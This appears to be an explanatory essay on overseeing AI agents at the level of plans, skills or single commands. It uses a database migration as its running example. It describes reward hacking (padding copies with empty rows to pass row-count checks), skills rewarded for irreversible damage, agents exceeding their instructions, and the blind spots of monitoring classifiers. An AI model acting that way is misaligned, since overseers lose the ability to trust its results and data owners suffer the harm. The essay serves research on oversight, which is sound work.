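# At what level of abstraction should humans oversee agents that invent their own subgoals?

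## Plans, skills and single actions as objects of oversight

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, acting on its surroundings and choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. Many agents now in use are language-model agents, in which a language model runs in a loop, calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the results. People often give such an agent a long task without breaking it down, so the agent picks its own subgoals, or intermediate results to aim for, and may write reusable procedures for itself. Anyone who wants to check and correct the agent has to decide how large a unit of its behaviour to examine.

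Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent writes a plan of five subgoals: list the tables on the old server, back them up, load them onto the new server, point the company's applications at it, and wipe the old server. For the second subgoal, the agent calls a skill, a reusable procedure that it wrote on an earlier job and named "back up a table and verify the copy". The skill issues six commands for each of the database's 24 tables, or 144 of the job's 240 commands. The agent composes the other 96 one at a time.

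A reviewer of the plan has five lines to read. They can see the order of the steps (the wipe comes last, after the switch) and any missing step, such as a trial run before the switch, but not what "back up" involves. A reviewer of the skill reads perhaps forty lines of code and finds that "verify" means comparing the number of rows in the original and the copy, so a copy with every phone number garbled would pass. But the code works on any table, so the reviewer cannot learn from it that today's job includes card payments or that the backup disk is nearly full.

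The reviewer of single commands sees everything the agent does to either server, but as 240 separate commands. Command 131 deletes a file in a temporary directory. The deletion is harmless if the file is a scratch copy that is no longer needed and disastrous if it is the only good backup, but the command looks the same in both cases. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, met this limit in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined customers' tool calls one at a time and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer behaviour.

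### The options framework

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has had exact terms for these levels since the 1990s. A *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment, here the contents and settings of both servers. A *primitive action* is the smallest act the agent can choose, here one shell command. After each action, the agent receives a numerical *reward* and the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process*. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

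All of this runs on a single clock, one action per tick. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added *temporal abstraction*, which means treating a stretch of many primitive actions as one decision. Their unit is the *option*, a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs.
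- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy, π, is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. Its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. Once the agent has chosen the option, it takes an action according to π and the environment moves to a new state. The option then either ends, with the probability β assigns to that state, or continues with another action from π. A primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the agent can choose between "run this command" and "back up this table" within the same set of options.

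A *high-level policy*, written μ, chooses the next option whenever the last one has ended. Sutton and colleagues proved that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms a *semi-Markov* decision process, one whose actions take varying amounts of time. The proof is short. For any option and starting state, the underlying process together with π and β already determines the expected reward along the way and the joint probabilities of where and when the option ends, and a semi-Markov process requires nothing more. Planning then needs two quantities for each option o started in state s, where k is the number of steps it happens to last:

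R(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

The value of a state under the high-level policy is then

V(s) = Σₒ μ(o | s) · [ R(s, o) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o) · V(s′) ]

The value of a state is an average over the options the high-level policy might choose there. Each option contributes the reward the agent collects while the option runs, plus the discounted value of the state in which it ends.

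Options make planning faster. Sutton and colleagues compared planning over single moves with planning over options that walk to a doorway, in a grid of four rooms. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of computation with the options gave every cell an accurate value, but two rounds with single moves gave accurate values only within two cells of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it, so the planner needed single moves as well.

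The equation includes the state in which an option ends and the total reward along the way, but not the path taken. Suppose two backup skills leave the servers in the same final state, but one sends the customers' records over an unencrypted connection. At this level the two skills are interchangeable unless the reward includes a penalty for doing that. A person overseeing an agent by reading a five-line plan has much the same problem, because the plan omits most of the detail of how each step will be carried out.

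Sutton and colleagues saw the loss as a weakness of the older semi-Markov theory, which treated long actions as indivisible units. An option is still a policy over primitive actions, so one can examine, change or interrupt it. Under their interruption rule, the agent uses its own value estimates to compare, at every step, continuing the option with choosing again. They showed that an agent can do better this way than by always finishing the option it chose. A human supervisor who stops an agent midway relies instead on their own judgement of what is going well.

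### How loosely the terms fit language-model agents

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a termination condition, and an interface through which other programs can call it. The first three match the option triple, to which they add the interface. They also list what an overseer can check or control at each level. For a tool, the overseer can check inputs and outputs against a specification and grant permission tool by tool. For a skill, the overseer can test whether its results are correct and safe, confine it to a sandbox, and trace where it came from. For a plan, they list only the consistency of its steps, and they enter "N/A" under governance because a plan does not persist after use. The "N/A" seems too dismissive, since a person can still refuse a plan before the agent acts on it.

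Skills fit the definition of options most closely when they are code. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a library of 78 Python skills for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The model acts as the high-level policy. It names a skill, the code runs until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health, and control returns to the model. Because the agent never sees the true state of the game, the paper adjusts the definition to use the history of observations and actions instead. Its initiation sets contain every possible history, so any skill may start at any time, and the sets can't help a reviewer keep a skill out of the wrong situation. The paper distinguishes these skills from instruction files, tools and written descriptions of how to reason, which people also call skills.

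On average across 14 models, the skills raised progress through the game from 0.69% to 1.98% and cut the cost of an episode by 86%. Agents with both skills and primitive actions reached 1.88%, at more than twice the cost of skills alone. Cupiał and colleagues nevertheless see a use for primitive actions, because no library can cover every situation. They show agents switching to single commands when no skill fitted, then returning to skills. An approved library therefore limits only the behaviour that passes through it, and in the database move 96 commands are run outside it.

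Skills written as prose constrain an agent only loosely. In *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes its own skills from experience, each with an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition in ordinary language. The model rereads the procedure at every step and generates the action itself. One skill tells the agent to set up some hypotheses and then take whatever exploratory action most reduces its uncertainty, which many different actions could satisfy. A person who approves the text is therefore approving only advice, because the policy consists of the text and the model that interprets it. Replacing the model changes the policy even if the text stays the same. The activation condition doesn't strictly control when a skill is used either. In the simpler of the paper's two selection methods, the agent picks the skill whose description best matches the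 current situation, even if the match is poor.

Plans have no exact counterpart in the options framework. The high-level policy chooses each option based on how the last one turned out, without committing to a list in advance. The five-line plan the agent writes before moving the database is better understood as a forecast of those choices. If the load fails on the seventeenth table, the agent will do something that isn't in the plan. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists drift from an earlier plan among the risks of agents that plan for themselves.

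### Before, during, after, and in training

Overseers choose both what to look at and when to look at it. *Approval* means consenting before the agent carries something out. *Monitoring* means watching the agent as it runs, with the power to stop it. *Review afterwards* means reading the record once the work is done. *Feedback in training* changes how the agent will behave on later jobs; a trainer can reward intermediate steps (process supervision) or only the final result (outcome supervision). Any of the four can apply to plans, skills or commands. For example, the company might approve the plan, monitor the commands as they run, and review the skill's log the next morning.

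IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, defined mostly by which steps need a person's approval. At the strictest, a person approves each of the 240 actions. The second requires approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, which would halt the move at least once for each of the 24 tables it loads. The third requires approval only for critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database, so the move would stop just once, before the wipe, if nothing goes wrong. At the loosest, a person observes, perhaps with an audit later. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

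People already move between these forms as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and interruption counts leave out errors that nobody noticed.

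Reviewing actions afterwards suits mistakes that someone can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible. At that rate, the database move would contain about two irreversible commands, and wiping the old server is surely one of them. Oversight can help with that command only if a person has to approve it first or can stop it very quickly.

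### The proposal to oversee from above

The idea of moving human attention up a level goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One of the paper's five problems is *scalable oversight*, or how to train an agent on an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. For an office-cleaning robot, the right objective might be how happy the user would be with its work after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend those hours on every training run. Using a quicker test, such as whether any dirt is visible, gives the robot an incentive to hide the dirt.

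"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which agents at different levels work on different timescales, as one of several remedies for scarce human feedback. A top-level agent takes a small number of very abstract actions and receives rewards just as rarely. It delegates each action to sub-agents and gives them a synthetic reward for doing the job correctly. These sub-agents may delegate further, down to primitive actions. The top-level agent can learn from sparse rewards because it doesn't have to learn the details, while the sub-agents get frequent rewards from above. A person would then have to judge only the few large results at the top. Amodei and colleagues proposed this as a research direction and did not test it experimentally.

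The paper raises the main difficulty in a footnote. Sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the human's. Suppose a top-level agent in the database move rewards a sub-agent whenever the row counts match. The sub-agent can earn that reward by padding a broken copy with empty rows. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward by behaviour the designers did not want, and it happens one level below the one the human oversees. Overseeing single actions instead is also hard. The paper considers having a person check risky exploratory actions, but notes that there may be too many of them, or that they may come too fast for anyone to judge.

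The proposal concerned rewards in training. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, suggests that people may also be able to follow a running agent's reasoning and correct it at the level of steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". According to the paper, these steps make sense to an observer, whereas the forces at a robot's joints mean little. The paper notes that not all the methods yield interpretable behaviour, and it supports its suggestion with an illustration but no measurements of human reviewers. Its summary of the field rates fifteen families of methods on how much each helps with exploration, transfer to new tasks, and working out which decisions led to a reward, but doesn't rate them on interpretability.

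The stairs example works because a person chose the words and knows what would count as reaching the stairs. When an agent invents its own subgoals, no person plays this role. Some methods of *skill discovery*, in which an agent learns skills that nobody specified, identify each skill only by an index or a vector of numbers. Klissarov and colleagues note that when a method infers such a label from behaviour, it ensures only that different labels go with distinguishable behaviour. A second network can tell skill 7 from skill 12, but the training does not ensure that a person could say what either skill is for.

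Language-model agents name their subgoals in plain words and often write their skills as readable code. The names help reviewers, but the agent chooses them, and a reviewer who approves "back up a table and verify the copy" may take "verify" to mean something other than what the code does. The agent may also rewrite the code after the next job and keep the name.

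## How agents come to have subgoals that nobody specified

Designers who let an agent form its own subgoals still choose what it optimizes when forming them. Some methods use only the reward for the whole task. Others reward the agent for behaving in varied ways or for finding something new. Language-model agents draw mostly on what the model learned in training. The choice affects which subgoals appear and whether a reviewer must read a sentence, a program or a vector of 1,024 numbers.

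### Options learned from the task reward

Many early methods for discovering options searched for useful states and then trained a policy to reach each one, which could take as much data as solving the whole task. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, dropped the separate search. The designer supplies the task reward and the number of options, for example four. Training then adjusts the high-level policy and each option's policy and termination condition to increase the expected discounted task reward. Any option may start in any state.

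The rule for when an option should end makes the same comparison as Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule. Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o from state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh there. The difference, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), is the option's *advantage*. Bacon and colleagues proved that the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the termination parameters ϑ is

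− Σ w(s, o) · ∂β(s, o)/∂ϑ · A(s, o)

The sum runs over all pairs of state and option. β(s, o) is the probability that option o ends in state s, and w(s, o) is larger for pairs that come up often and early. Because of the minus sign, training makes an option less likely to end in states where continuing has a higher value than choosing again, and more likely to end where continuing has a lower value. Suppose all 24 tables in the database move have reached the new server. Continuing with the option that loads tables has a value of 6, and choosing again has a value of 9. The advantage is −3, so the update makes the option more likely to end in that state.

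Bacon and colleagues tried this in the same grid of four rooms that Sutton and colleagues had used. The learned options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had programmed the algorithm to treat doorways as useful. A map of the grid, shaded by the probability of termination, shows this pattern. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for going up and the other for going down. People can interpret both results easily because they can draw the whole grid or watch the whole screen, but they can't map every possible condition of two database servers.

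But the same gradient tends to shorten the options. Primitive actions alone are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to keep an option running. The effect is clearest when the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value. V(s) then equals the highest Q(s, o), so the best option has an advantage of zero and every other option has a negative one. As a result, training can raise termination probabilities but never lower them. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports this result in Atari games, where the probability of termination quickly rose to 100%. Each option then lasted a single step, so a reviewer would have as many decisions to check as the agent took primitive actions.

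Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option nearly as good as the best one would continue. Harb and colleagues justified this correction on the grounds that choosing takes computation, so the agent should receive a penalty η each time it switches. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ at 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9. In the maze-like game Amidar, options trained with this penalty ended at intersections, where the player has a decision to make.

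One setting of the cost raised the score from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in another game, Hero. A different setting scored 0 in Hero. The right value depends on how large the rewards are in each environment, so designers have to tune it. In doing so, they also change, perhaps unintentionally, how many decisions a reviewer will see.

Options can also fail in the opposite way, when a single one runs the whole time and a reviewer learns nothing from knowing which option is active. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) traces this to training a high-level policy alongside the options. The policy avoids the bad options, which therefore get no reward signal to improve.

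In *Options of Interest*, Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) reduced both problems somewhat by learning how suitable each option is in each state and weighting the high-level policy's choices accordingly. Their options were more specialized, but what an option specialized in could change with the reward. A simulated running robot first learned to go forward by dragging its limbs with option 0 and hopping with option 1. After the reward changed to favour running backward, option 0 went forward and option 1 went backward, so a label such as "hop forward" for option 1 would no longer have been correct. Klissarov and colleagues still list a general cure for degenerate options as an open problem. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the method to networks that route each input to a few specialized parts.

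### Skills learned for being distinguishable

Eysenbach and colleagues removed the task reward altogether from the first stage of training. Their method, DIAYN (the initials of the paper's title), starts with a fixed number of skill labels and draws one at random for each episode. A single policy receives the current state and the label z. A second network, the discriminator, receives only the state and estimates which label is active. At each step the policy's reward is

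r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label, p(z) is the probability of drawing that label, and the logarithms are natural. With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8 and its logarithm is −2.08. If the discriminator assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11 + 2.08 = 1.97. If the state contains no information about the label, the reward is 0, because q is then also 1/8. If the state is typical of some other skill and q is 0.01, the reward is −2.53.

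As the two networks improve together, each skill comes to visit states that distinguish it from the others. The full objective also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. This pushes the skills further apart, because a skill that acts randomly stays recognizable only if it keeps well away from the others. DIAYN draws the labels with equal probability throughout training because an earlier method that also learned the probabilities soon sampled only a handful of skills.

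Training produces a set of numbered behaviours. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips, and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to hop, balance and dive. Some skills happened to solve the standard benchmark task, and a designer can find those afterwards by measuring the task reward of each skill. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this could reduce human supervision, since people would not have to give feedback while the skills form. Their argument depends on the agent being able to try things out with essentially no consequences, which is true in a simulator but not on a company's live servers.

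The reward formula has no term for what people want. Suppose one of a household robot's eight skills breaks a vase and the other seven don't. The broken vase identifies the skill from then on, and if the discriminator is 90% sure, the robot receives a reward of 1.97 at each later step, the same as it would for walking to the door and waiting there. Permanent damage has an advantage as a signal because it stays visible. An agent that practised this way on the company's database could earn as much reward by emptying a table as by backing it up.

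A reviewer can watch recordings of each skill, but one recording may not show what the skill will do on the next run. Klissarov and colleagues describe Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS), a successor to DIAYN developed in response to the finding that DIAYN's skills can have unpredictable effects. DADS rewards a skill when knowing its label makes the next state easier to predict. Recordings of such skills should be more informative, but DADS still rewards harmful skills as much as helpful ones if their effects are equally predictable.

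### Managers that set goals in a learned space

Another family of methods uses the kind of delegation that Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which a manager learns from the task reward and a worker gets a separate reward for reaching the manager's goals. Dayan and Hinton called this feudal reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. In later versions, a network compresses each observation into a vector, and the manager's goals are vectors in the same space. Klissarov and colleagues describe two such systems. In FeUdal Networks (2017), the goal is a direction, and the worker's reward measures how closely recent changes in the state point that way. In HIRO (2018), the goal is a desired change in the state, and the worker's reward falls in proportion to how far it misses that change.

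Neither kind of goal gives a reviewer much to read. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, a system whose goals a person can look at. Its world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, turns camera images into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Choosing so many numbers would be hard for the manager, so another network compresses the vectors into short codes. Each code has eight positions, each with eight possible values, which gives about 16.8 million codes. The manager picks a code every eight steps, and a decoder expands it into a full goal vector. The worker's reward is highest when the vector for the current state matches the goal in both direction and length.

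The manager maximizes the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching states that the compression network reproduces poorly, which suggests that those states are new. The manager may therefore choose any goal partly to earn this bonus, and we can't tell from the goal alone how much the bonus influenced the choice.

Because the world model learns by reconstructing camera images, it can also turn a goal vector into an image. Hafner and colleagues show this with a four-legged robot in a maze. The robot sees only through its own camera and earns a reward only while it touches a particular object. Director solved all four mazes, while the same kind of agent without a manager solved only the smallest. In one maze, the decoded goals showed first a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, then a brown wall behind it.

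The goal in the last image got the robot to step onto the reward object, which stood in front of the brown wall, but someone who saw only that image would conclude that the robot was heading for the wall. The image shows where the manager is steering the worker, and a viewer has to work out why. A viewer also can't treat it as a forecast of the next eight steps, because the manager often picks the most distant goals that the worker can achieve. The camera images are only 64 pixels on each side, so a small object that matters may not be visible.

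In *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) point out that Director's manager can also set goals that the worker cannot reach, because its compression network trains on every stored state regardless of where the agent is now. They replaced that network with several modules, each of which learns to produce states the agent could reach in a set number of steps, and let the manager choose among them. They kept one unrestricted module because the others can settle too early on a few familiar moves. They aimed to improve control, and performance improved in their tests. Reachable goals should also make the decoded images a better guide to what the agent will do, but nobody seems to have tested this with human viewers.

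Hafner and colleagues made a design choice in Director that matters more for oversight than they suggest. The worker receives no task reward, so the goal vector fully determines what the worker is trying to do. When they gave the worker the task reward too, performance improved further, but the worker then had an incentive that the decoded image of the goal doesn't show. A designer who cares only about scores would choose that version.

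### Subgoals that check only a few features

A goal vector or goal image describes a whole state, including parts that are irrelevant to the goal. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (September 2026) contrast this with learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who has just managed to balance tries to recreate their speed and posture, and ignores the weather and the colour of their shirt. Their method tries to identify the parts of the state that matter for each subgoal.

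The agent explores with a novelty score that falls as it sees similar states more often. When a state scores more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent collects some dull states from around the same time and works out which parts of the image account for the difference. In simple games, it resets one object at a time to how it looked in the dull state, and an object matters if resetting it makes the novelty score drop sharply. This works only when objects contribute to the score more or less independently.

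For *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is notoriously hard to explore, the method uses a pretrained vision model to divide the image into objects. It then estimates each object's Shapley value, its average contribution to the novelty score over every order in which the objects could be added. The agent keeps the objects with high values and stores what they looked like. It uses these stored objects to build a classifier that outputs 1 when a later state matches them and 0 when it doesn't. This single output defines the subgoal, ends the option, and serves as the reward for training the option's policy.

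Bagaria and colleagues tested the method on three games in which rewards are rare. It beat two agents without options and a version of itself that required the whole image to match. An agent that reaches fewer subgoals also explores less and so finds worse ones, which complicates the last comparison. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in *Montezuma's Revenge* in which both versions worked from the same fixed set of novel states. The version that checked a few features finished with an average score of about 1,100 over four runs, and the full-image version scored 0.

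The gap is convincing evidence against requiring an exact match. The full-image version accepted almost no difference in any pixel, so a change in the score display could prevent a match. The gap is weaker evidence about systems like Director, which reward a worker for getting closer to a goal, because Bagaria and colleagues did not run Director or any other system with a softer measure of similarity.

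These subgoals are unusually easy to inspect, because a person can see boxes drawn around the parts of the image that each classifier checks. One classifier checks whether the player has the sword near two skulls. Another, in a game about keys and doors, checks whether the agent has entered the locked room with the ball, wherever the key is. A person can also use the boxes to spot bad subgoals. One classifier fires when the player picks up a key with exactly one life left, apparently only because the agent had one life left when it first did so. Others depend on moving enemies, which the agent does not control. The number of options in *Montezuma's Revenge* levelled off at around 200, few enough for one person to review and delete the bad ones.

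But a reviewer can't learn from the boxes about anything outside them. Suppose the method ran on the database move and produced a classifier that fires when the new server lists 24 tables. The option would earn its full reward whether the tables held good data or garbled phone numbers. Because the subgoal ignores most of the state, the agent can reuse it in many situations, but the subgoal also places no limit on side effects.

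### Subgoals in text and skills in code

Language-model agents can produce subgoals without any of this machinery. In the database move, the model receives the company's request, perhaps looks at the old server, and writes its five-line plan as text. The plan reflects what the model learned from human writing and from later training on tasks, and no separate procedure optimizes it. *SLEA-RL* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a common form of that later training, in which the model attempts the same task several times, receives a reward only at the end of each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Any subgoals it wrote in those attempts are reinforced too, whether or not they helped.

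An agent usually discards plans like this when the task ends, but it keeps its skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, traces these libraries back to systems such as Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, which stored its skills as code. By 2025 developers had extended the idea to agents that browse the web and write software. A skill may now be a program, written instructions, a graph of steps, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights for the model). A reviewer can read all of these except the adapter. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on the code-sharing site GitHub, finds that a skill is typically a folder. The study divides a skill's life into acquisition, retrieval and evolution.

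To acquire a skill, a model reads the record of earlier work and writes down what seems reusable. Systems vary considerably in what they do next. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, describes daVinci-kernel, a system that writes code for graphics processors. It adds a new skill to its library only after running the code and confirming a reproducible speedup. This tests the skill itself, though only for speed.

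Wang and Jiang use a weaker filter. Their agent keeps a library of strategies from its best runs and warnings from its worst. The same model that does the tasks writes these entries in ordinary language. Each entry's quality score is the reward for the whole run it came from. When a section of the library is full, a new entry is added only if its score is higher than the lowest one there.

Suppose the agent moves a database successfully and happens to skip the verification. The lesson "skip verification to save time" could enter the library with a perfect score, because a lesson is scored by the run it came from, not by the quality of its advice. Taken literally, this rule also ranks a warning from a complete failure below one from a near miss, which is odd.

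Retrieval determines which entries affect a given action. At each step, Wang and Jiang's system usually looks for earlier situations whose text resembles that of the current one, and adds two strategies and one warning to the model's prompt. Someone who reads the whole library therefore knows what advice exists, but not which three pieces will be in the prompt when the model is about to wipe the old server.

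When models repeatedly revise an agent's skills without feedback, they tend to keep what they would have written anyway and lose the rest. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had models revise skills repeatedly with no task, test run or judge to guide them. For comparison, each model also wrote skills on the same topics from a one-sentence description. After 30 rounds, the revised skills had kept roughly 84% of the items that matched what the model would have written and 23% of the others. Agents that used the revised skills performed worse.

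The items most likely to be lost are those an expert adds because the model wouldn't think of them. If someone at the company had written "compare checksums for any table with card payments" into the backup skill, that line would probably disappear. Feedback from real runs might protect it, but only if the line made a difference in at least one of them.

*SkillZip* (2026) found that an agent's skill files can keep getting longer after they have stopped gaining new content, because the agent adds each new note to the end. It proposes merging each addition with the existing rules as it arrives. Reviewers would then have less to read, but they would have to trust the merging.

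*Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) instead moves parts of a skill from prose into code. Its system breaks the skill into small operations, turns the well-specified ones into validated programs, and leaves those that depend on context to the model. In the database move, a program would count rows, while the model would still decide whether an odd-looking table is safe to copy. Performance improved by up to 32.33% over earlier methods. The split would also help a reviewer see which parts of a skill will run as written and which the model will interpret afresh each time.

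The table below compares the forms subgoals can take, using the database move as the example. It leaves out subgoals that exist only as patterns of activity inside a network, which a reviewer cannot read directly.

| Form of subgoal | Example in the database move | What a reviewer can read | How the reading can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A complete snapshot of how the new server should look | Every detail of the target | Nothing marks which details matter, and the agent may be unable to reproduce them all |
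| Latent vector | 1,024 numbers that stand for a condition of the servers | Recordings of what the agent does, or a decoded image if the system has a decoder | The image can show a target that the agent will never reach, or miss a small but important detail |
| Classifier | A check that fires when the new server lists 24 tables | The features that count, and past cases in which the check fired | Any state with those features passes, whatever else has gone wrong |
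| Text | "Back up the tables" | A purpose in ordinary words | The reviewer and the model may understand the words differently |
| Code | The skill "back up a table and verify the copy" | Every instruction that will run | The name may suggest a stronger check than the code performs, and the effect depends on the data |

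## Checking each action

An agent working on a computer can pursue a subgoal only through tool calls, whether the subgoal is a sentence or a vector of 1,024 numbers, and software can hold each call until someone approves it. Usually the software does this with a permission prompt. The language model writes a call, such as a shell command, and the program running the agent checks it against lists of what the user has already allowed or forbidden. If the lists don't settle whether the call can run, the program pauses and shows it to the user, who can approve it, approve it and ask not to see similar ones again, or refuse. If the user refuses, the model receives a notice instead of the command's output and has to try something else.

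Claude Code kept this default for most users until August 2026. Its prompts covered every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

### What a prompt shows

Suppose the agent confuses the two servers' names at the end of the database move and writes a command that would wipe the new server, which is live by then. The plan doesn't show the mistake, because its last line correctly reads "wipe the old server". The backup skill's code doesn't show it either, because the agent writes the wipe command itself. The error is only in the command, so a reviewer who reads the command and knows which server is which can reject it before it runs.

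A reviewer who checks each action doesn't need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Even if the agent had learned skills that nobody could interpret, the reviewer could still block a command that would wipe a live server. The reviewer also sees the exact command that will run, and so doesn't have to rely on a plan that may misdescribe what the agent goes on to do.

But a reviewer can't always tell from the text of a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A settings file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but removes the source code and its whole history in another.

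Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A language model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the workspace. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a routine command runs a tool that damages a file it should leave alone. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

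Caper can undo only what happens inside its own container, so it cuts off the network while a command runs. The commands in the database move act on two other machines, so to use this method the company would need working copies of both servers for the agent to practise on.

Most products offer reviewers much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical prompt in production shows a raw command on a single line, which gives less information than a plan or a preview of a file edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. Of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31.

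### Software in the reviewer's place

Claude Code's auto mode automates the approval of actions. In the original design, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run unchecked. Edits to files inside the project also go unchecked, because people can review them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, which is a language model instructed to allow or block each action.

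The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it answers "block", it considers the action again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. In the database move, that would mean roughly one needless block in 240 commands. The second stage also lets more bad actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%.

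The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Nothing the agent writes about its subgoals can influence the decision, which is the main advantage of checking actions. The drawback is that the classifier may not know what a command refers to. If the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

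In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI has a comparable check for its coding agent, Codex, but it reviews only actions that need to leave a sandbox. It approved 99.1% of those actions on internal traffic. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan.

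### People and software on the same commands

To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, which took place in a purpose-built test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

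The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so the other 110, about one in ten of all the commands, would have passed both. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

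If a person had to approve every command in the database move, they would go through more than 200 prompts before reaching the wipe at the end. The wipe is the most dangerous command of the job, and the reviewer would see it when they were least likely to read it.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people may look harder at a command that threatens their own work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If careless testers clicked through prompts faster, they would have reached the fiftieth sooner, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The low rate of needless blocks on staff traffic makes this less worrying,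 although that rate comes from an earlier version.

These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they do make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often a database administrator would catch a threat to their own database. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

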